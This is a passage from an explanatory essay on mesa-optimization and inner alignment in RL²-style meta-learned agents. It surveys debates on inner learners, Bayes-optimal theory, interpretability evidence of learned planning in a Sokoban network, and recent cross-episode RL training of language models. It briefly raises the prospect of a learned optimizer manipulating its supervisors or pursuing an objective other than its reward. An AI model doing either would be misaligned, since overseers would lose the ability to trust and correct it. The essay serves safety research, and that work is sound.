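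Gwern's account also offers little support for mesa-optimization. If training compiles the strategy, most of the search takes place in the outer loop, and the trained network updates some counts and uses them to choose an action. Choosing the arm with the highest estimate could be called a search over five possibilities, with the estimate as the objective. The 2019 definition doesn't clearly exclude this, but if it counts, a very small calculation is enough to make a network a mesa-optimizer, and the term no longer identifies anything especially dangerous.

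### Mesa-search and mesa-control

Abram Demski responded to the exchange by distinguishing two kinds of inner optimizer. A mesa-searcher looks through options and chooses one that scores well. A mesa-controller steers toward a goal without searching, much as a thermostat keeps a room warm by reacting to the temperature. A mesa-controller sounds less dangerous, because a system that searches with a model of the world might find a plan for manipulating its supervisors, which a thermostat could not do.

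Demski thought an inner learning algorithm might be an exception, because even without searching, it could adapt to new situations and behave in ways nobody had anticipated. Demski suggested that training might build a second learner inside a system that already has one because rewards in the outer loop were too sparse or its updates too slow. Hubinger's simpler reason was that the outer algorithm can learn from an action only after the agent has taken it, so the model itself has to do any learning needed to choose well. In RL², the hidden state does this learning, since the weights stay fixed during a trial.

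Demski then asked when such adaptation should count as learning, and used the weather as an example. If rain always lasts two days, a forecasting model can learn that fact. If one rainy day makes another more likely, a model with fixed weights will predict a higher chance of rain after a rainy day, which looks a little like learning from one example. If long spells of rain are especially likely to continue, its forecasts will keep improving as it sees more rainy days. If all these patterns also change over time, a good forecaster has to adapt to so many possibilities that it begins to resemble a general learning algorithm, although no new agent has appeared inside it.

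Demski wanted to reserve the term "mesa-learner" for a system with a general-purpose learning algorithm. A system that only recognizes which familiar task it faces is doing "task location". The network that Younger and colleagues trained on sixteen logical functions was clearly doing task location, but Demski did not know which description fitted the reinforcement learning networks. Shah doubted that there was a sharp boundary between the two, and said the difference was more like that between warm and hot water than between water and ice.

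In the post, Demski first called the emergence of learning algorithms significant evidence that mesa-optimization is common. The discussion led Demski to revise this to a small amount of evidence, but Demski still expected inner alignment problems to be frequent.

### Conjecture's four conditions

If inner learning needs only ordinary ingredients, it should appear far beyond experiments like RL². Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post from an AI safety company, makes this argument. It gives four conditions for RL² to arise:

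- The agent's observations correlate with reward.
- Its observations also correlate with its past actions.
- It has a memory that persists over time.
- It trains on a distribution of tasks.

The first two conditions let the agent work out which actions have brought it closer to reward. Memory lets it refine this information, and varied tasks make the information useful. In most games and robot simulations, an agent can see how its actions change the world and which states bring reward. Capable agents usually need memory, and an agent without any can sometimes store information in its surroundings. Conjecture argues that tasks vary even in "solve this maze", which is a family of tasks if the starting position changes or if the agent's own randomness brings it to the same place by different routes.

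Conjecture calls this last argument somewhat pedantic, and it is the weakest of the four. If an agent can see exactly where it is in a fixed maze, one rule that assigns a direction to every position works from any starting point. The agent has nothing to find out and doesn't need to remember how it arrived. Duan and colleagues expected adaptation only where different tasks require different strategies. The agent must also be unable to tell immediately which task it has. Many realistic tasks meet these conditions, so inner adaptation is probably common, but varied starting positions alone don't produce it.

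Conjecture calls RL² an instance of learned optimization, but then concedes that RL² is not itself the thing to worry about. The main concern is agents that have learned to search or plan, and the post offers only what it calls weak indications that larger RL² systems will do so. It considers the most convincing one to be a formula from a 2019 paper by Ortega and colleagues:

P(a | h) = ∫ P(a | ψ, h) P(ψ | h) dψ

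Here h is the history so far, ψ is the hidden facts about the task, such as the win rates of a bandit, and a is the best action. An agent might approximate the integral by simulating several worlds that fit the history, finding the best action in each, and weighting the results by how likely each world is, which would resemble planning. Conjecture acknowledges that a network could instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole integral directly.

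Taken literally, the formula also describes a different policy from the one that RL² training rewards. In the two-pull bandit, an arm that has just won has a 2/3 chance of being the better arm, so a policy that follows the formula repeats it only two thirds of the time, as Thompson sampling would. That policy earns an average reward of about 1.028 per trial, while always repeating a winning arm earns 1.083. The formula's resemblance to planning is therefore doubtful evidence of what a trained RL² network computes.

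### Did anyone intend the inner learner?

One danger Hubinger and colleagues describe is that training might produce an optimizer nobody asked for. RL² is a poor example of this because Duan and colleagues set out to train a learner. When an agent forgot where the target was, they called this a departure from the intended behavior. Hubinger and colleagues recognize the difference and describe such work as meta-learning that tries to use mesa-optimization.

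The DeepMind case is less clear. In Scholl's account, the researchers were surprised when the inner learner appeared, but Wang and colleagues present their method as a deliberate extension of Hochreiter's work to reinforcement learning. Both could be true if the surprise came before they designed the published experiments.

In RL², people chose the training tasks and the reward, but not the algorithm that the network would use or any objective inside it. The inner alignment problem could therefore arise even when people want a system to learn, because the resulting learner might pursue something other than the reward.

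Other groups had earlier trained recurrent networks on memory tasks such as the water maze, and these networks are better candidates than RL² for unintended inner learning. Like RL², they had to discover something new in each trial and use it, but the researchers were not trying to produce a learning algorithm.

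## What researchers found inside trained networks, 2019 to 2026

The 2020 dispute was about how trained networks work internally, but nearly all the evidence came from their behavior. Other researchers had already worked out what a network trained like RL² should compute. Later studies compared the activations of trained networks with that prediction, and some traced how the weights produce a plan.

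### What the theory predicts

In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), Ortega, Wang and colleagues argue that training on a distribution of tasks pushes a network with memory toward the Bayes-optimal policy, although nobody programs Bayes' rule into it. Their simplest case is a network that predicts coin tosses. For each training sequence, a program draws a coin with an unknown bias and tosses it repeatedly. Suppose a sequence starts with heads, heads, tails. Coins that land heads about two times in three are the most likely to produce this start, so they are overrepresented among the training sequences that have it, by exactly the amount given by Bayes' rule. The network can't tell which coin it is seeing, so its best forecast for the fourth toss is the average heads probability across those sequences. If the biases are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the formula for a bandit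 arm's expected win rate also applies here and gives a 3/5 chance of heads.

To predict the next toss, the hidden state needs to hold only two numbers, the count of heads and the count of tails. These counts are a sufficient statistic, meaning that they retain everything about past tosses that matters for the prediction. For a bandit, the sufficient statistic is the number of wins and losses for each arm. Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 recurrent units on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its hidden states in two dimensions. The states formed a lattice much like the one the theory predicts, in which heads then tails leads to the same point as tails then heads.

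Choosing actions is harder than forecasting. If an expert who knew each training task supplied the best actions, and the network learned to predict them, it would arrive at the formula that Conjecture took as a hint of planning, which averages the best action over the possible tasks. Ortega and colleagues derive this formula for Thompson sampling. RL² has no expert and trains on reward alone. The Bayes-optimal policy instead picks the action with the highest

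Q(a | h) = E[rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … | h, a],

which is the expected reward from now until the end of the trial, given the history h and assuming the best possible choices later.

Wang and colleagues' task with an informative arm distinguishes a policy that averages over experts' choices from the Bayes-optimal policy. An expert who already knew which arm gave a reward of 5 would never pull the informative arm, so the averaged policy gives that arm a probability of zero. The Bayes-optimal policy pulls it first, and so did the trained network.

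All this assumes that training has fully optimized the network. Ortega and colleagues call that a very strong assumption, and it didn't hold on the largest RL² bandit problems, where TRPO failed to fully optimize the network.

Ortega and colleagues also argue that inner learning can arise without a designed family of tasks. A predictor with a finite number of memory states that reads one endless stream of data must return to some memory state again and again. Each time it does, the source of the data may be in a different condition, which the predictor has to infer from what comes next. The stretches between these returns therefore work like separate tasks. They warn that developers can't easily control what a system learns this way, and describe undesirable results as an open problem in AI safety. The argument shows that the conditions for inner learning are common, but not how capable the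 resulting learner would be.

### Comparing a network with a Bayes-optimal agent

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each 20 steps long with a known optimal solution. (Mikulik had also co-written "Risks from Learned Optimization".) They trained ten networks on each task, starting from different random weights. The networks behaved differently early in training but converged, and by the end their forecasts and rewards were almost identical to those of the Bayes-optimal agent.

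To compare the two agents' internal computations, Mikulik and colleagues treated both as state machines. A state machine has an internal state that changes with every input, and its output depends on that state and the input. Machine M simulates machine N if every state of N can be translated into a state of M so that, for any series of inputs, the translated states follow M's rules and the outputs agree.

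Simulation can work in only one direction. Suppose one machine remembers the exact order of coin tosses and another only counts heads and tails, but both make the same forecasts. The counting machine can simulate the first, because each sequence gives a single count. The first can't simulate the counting machine, because a count of two heads and one tail could have come from three different sequences.

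Mikulik and colleagues trained a small network to translate states between the trained networks and the Bayes-optimal agent, then measured the errors in both states and outputs. The Bayes-optimal agent simulated the trained networks well, but the trained networks did not always simulate the Bayes-optimal agent well. The researchers suspect that the networks retained unnecessary details, such as the order of events, because nothing in training rewards a network for discarding them.

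In the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks often matched those of the Bayes-optimal agent about as well as the states of trained networks did. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to map each history to a different state, so a flexible translator can recover the counts even though the network has learned nothing. The outputs do distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. But any network that preserves its history and plays almost optimally should pass the successful half of this test, however it computes its actions from that history. For bandits, comparing internal states therefore adds little to comparing behavior.

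Matching the Bayes-optimal agent's behavior perfectly also wouldn't show that a network searches. In principle, a Bayes-optimal bandit player could choose each arm by considering every possible result, the best response to it, and so on to the last pull. Mikulik and colleagues found that this took too much computation, so they calculated Gittins indices in advance. During play, their "Bayes-optimal" agent pulled the arm with the highest index, without searching.

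Alver and Precup compared RL² with a control agent whose memory they erased after the first episode, but which they then told which task it was in. They tested both agents in a bandit where one of two arms always gave a reward, and in a corridor with the goal at one end or the other. Both agents explored in the first episode and went straight for the reward afterward, earning about the same. The information RL² carried forward was therefore about as useful as being told the task. Identifying one of two tasks takes only one bit of information, so the experiment fits Demski's "task location" but can't show what happens in richer environments.

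Alver and Precup use the same idea to explain a failure that Houthooft and colleagues reported in 2018. An RL² agent that had learned to make a simulated four-legged robot run forward couldn't make it run backward. Running backward was not among its training tasks, so its memory could not represent that task.

Taken together, this work supports Gwern's account of compressed inference, which involves learning but needs no search.

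### A recurrent network that searches

Better evidence of internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban well using model-free reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner or model of the game. The network's hidden state is a stack of grids, called channels, that line up with the squares of the board. Its three layers run three times before every move. Giving the network extra time to process the opening position raised its solve rate by 4.7%, which suggests planning but doesn't prove it.

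In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside such a network. They defined a planner as something that forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They trained simple classifiers to read the hidden state at one square and predict which way the agent would next push a box off it. These did far better than classifiers that saw only the board. The predicted directions formed routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the network first formed a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Changing the decoded plans also changed what the agent did.

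Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how a network of the same design builds its plans. They found that 59 of its 96 channels carried planned movements. High activation at a square in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box there will go right. The process works roughly as follows:

- The network marks the first squares of possible paths next to boxes and targets.
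- Learned weights extend these paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation, which spreads back along a path and removes its last few steps, so that an alternative can take over.
- Where two paths conflict, the directions suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

To check that the network relied on these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what each had stored from earlier steps, leaving only what the network could recompute from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels this way cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The difference wasn't just due to the number of channels, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. Editing the movement channels made the agent take a different action, chosen by the researchers,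 in 88% of attempts. The main features of the mechanism also appeared in four other networks that started from different random weights.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. They also report a difference, which they call benign, between its internal values and its training reward. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, so shorter solutions received more reward, but the activations that score a path don't measure its length. The network usually prefers short paths because they are the first to connect a box to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

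The network searches among possible paths, so it clearly meets one requirement of the 2019 definition. Whether it also has an explicitly represented objective is more debatable. The network represents the targets, and activation spreading from them supports the paths that reach them. Taufeeque and colleagues believe that the activations resemble a value function, which estimates how much reward an action will lead to. But the same activations represent both the path and its score, and when two paths are equally good, a bias in the weights determines which one the network takes. Readers who accept "connect boxes to targets" as an objective stored in those activations will call the network a mesa-optimizer, but those who expect a separate representation of the goal, used to judge each plan, may not.

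The result shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce search without a built-in planner, which had been doubted in the earlier dispute. Sokoban levels are also too varied for a network to store a solution to each, and Hubinger and colleagues expected search to be useful in such situations. The result is weaker evidence about RL². The Sokoban player sees the whole board, so it has no hidden facts to discover, and the network plans within a single game instead of learning from one attempt to the next. Its grid-shaped memory and repeated processing also suit path-finding much better than the GRU network in RL² does.

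### Language models trained across episodes

Since late 2025, researchers have trained large language models with the RL² pattern. The text of earlier attempts stays in the model's context (the input it can read) and replaces the hidden state.

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with up to three attempts at each task. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a reflection on what went wrong, and training rewarded the reflection based on the result of the next attempt. The comparison model was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on separate attempts, with the same number of attempts per update. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on its first attempt and within three attempts. Webshop is a simulated online shop where the model must find a suitable product.

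| Task | Ordinary RL, first attempt | Cross-episode RL, first attempt | Ordinary RL, within three | Cross-episode RL, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

On Minesweeper and Webshop, the cross-episode model did worse at first but much better by the third attempt. An objective that covers the whole trial can favor this tradeoff, as in the bandit with one known and one uncertain arm. The gain on Sokoban must have another source, because the whole board is visible. The model probably learned not to repeat a failed plan.

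The training differs from RL² in that a trial ends as soon as the model succeeds. The model therefore never has to repeat a success, whereas the RL² maze agent had to find the same target again. The model's performance also depends heavily on its written reflections. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the record of past moves in the context, success on Sokoban within three attempts fell to 34.8%. When they kept only the reflections, it was 56.4%.

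These tests mostly used the same kinds of task as training. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to new games. They trained Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, with three episodes per task and a reward for each success. The test games were a maze in which the model saw only its immediate surroundings, and Mastermind, where the player deduces a hidden code from feedback on each guess.

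In the third episode, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 55% of mazes, compared with 45% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same games and 22% before either kind of training. In Mastermind it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 21% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 27% before either kind of training. A 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. That comparison somewhat favors the smaller model, because Lin and colleagues picked whichever version from the training run did best on the test games.

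The evidence for better exploration is weaker than the evidence for greater success. After failing the first episode, the cross-episode model visited an average of 4.69 new places in the second, but ordinary reinforcement learning had already raised that average from 1.64 to 4.11.

Language models also start with some ability to adapt, unlike the randomly initialized networks of 2016. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) showed models their own earlier answers with a numerical reward for each, and asked them to try again. The answers improved on arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and simulated science experiments, without any cross-episode training. Song and colleagues infer that the models perform reinforcement learning because their behavior looks like it, which they call a "duck test". Because models can improve this way without cross-episode training, the effect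 of that training is best measured as the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning.

**A bias toward greedy choices.** In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the strategies that language models learn on bandits. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 50-pull bandits and tested them for up to 300 pulls. At every step, a program gave the models each arm's pull count and average reward, which RL² had to keep in memory. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average reward per pull from 0.79 to between 1.01 and 1.05, about the same as UCB1's 1.04.

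The trained models also settled on an arm sooner, and sometimes on the wrong one. The clearest case was a model rewarded for matching UCB1's choices. In five of the 64 test bandits (7.8%), it never returned to the best arm after pull 50, compared with two (3.1%) for UCB1 and none for the original model. The model trained on the bandit's own reward did this in only one, so the evidence of serious failures is thin, although that model's written explanations also mostly favored the arm with the highest average.

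The imitating model's explanations suggest why it gave up on arms. UCB1 gives each arm a bonus of C√(log t / N), where t is the total number of pulls and N is the number of times that arm has been pulled. An unused arm's bonus slowly grows with t, so UCB1 eventually tries the arm again. In 98% of its explanations, the model used C√(log(N + 1) / N) instead. This bonus doesn't change while the arm goes unused, so the model can abandon the arm permanently. Chen and colleagues found that the altered formula predicted the model's choices better than UCB1's formula did, although the model often made arithmetic mistakes.

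### Evidence on inner objectives

A model that abandons the best arm may still be pursuing reward with a poor strategy. To show that it has a different objective, researchers would need a test in which the two explanations predict different choices. Taufeeque et al. could construct one for Sokoban because they had traced how the network scores its paths. Jiang et al. and Lin et al. studied success rates, exploration and transfer, which show how well the models adapt but not what objective, if any, the models represent internally.

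A limited search found no 2026 study of the internal workings or inner objective of an agent trained as in RL². The closest was Liang and Lai's *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026), which studies transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It proves that a simplified transformer block with fixed weights can carry out standard reinforcement learning updates on the experience in its context. Liang and Lai also trained transformers on small random MDPs and found the weight structure that their construction predicts. This is much more direct evidence of a reinforcement learning algorithm inside a network than the reward curves from 2016. But they trained the transformers to copy a teacher that already used the algorithm, whereas the outer loop in RL² supplies only rewards, so the network can learn any method that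 earns them.
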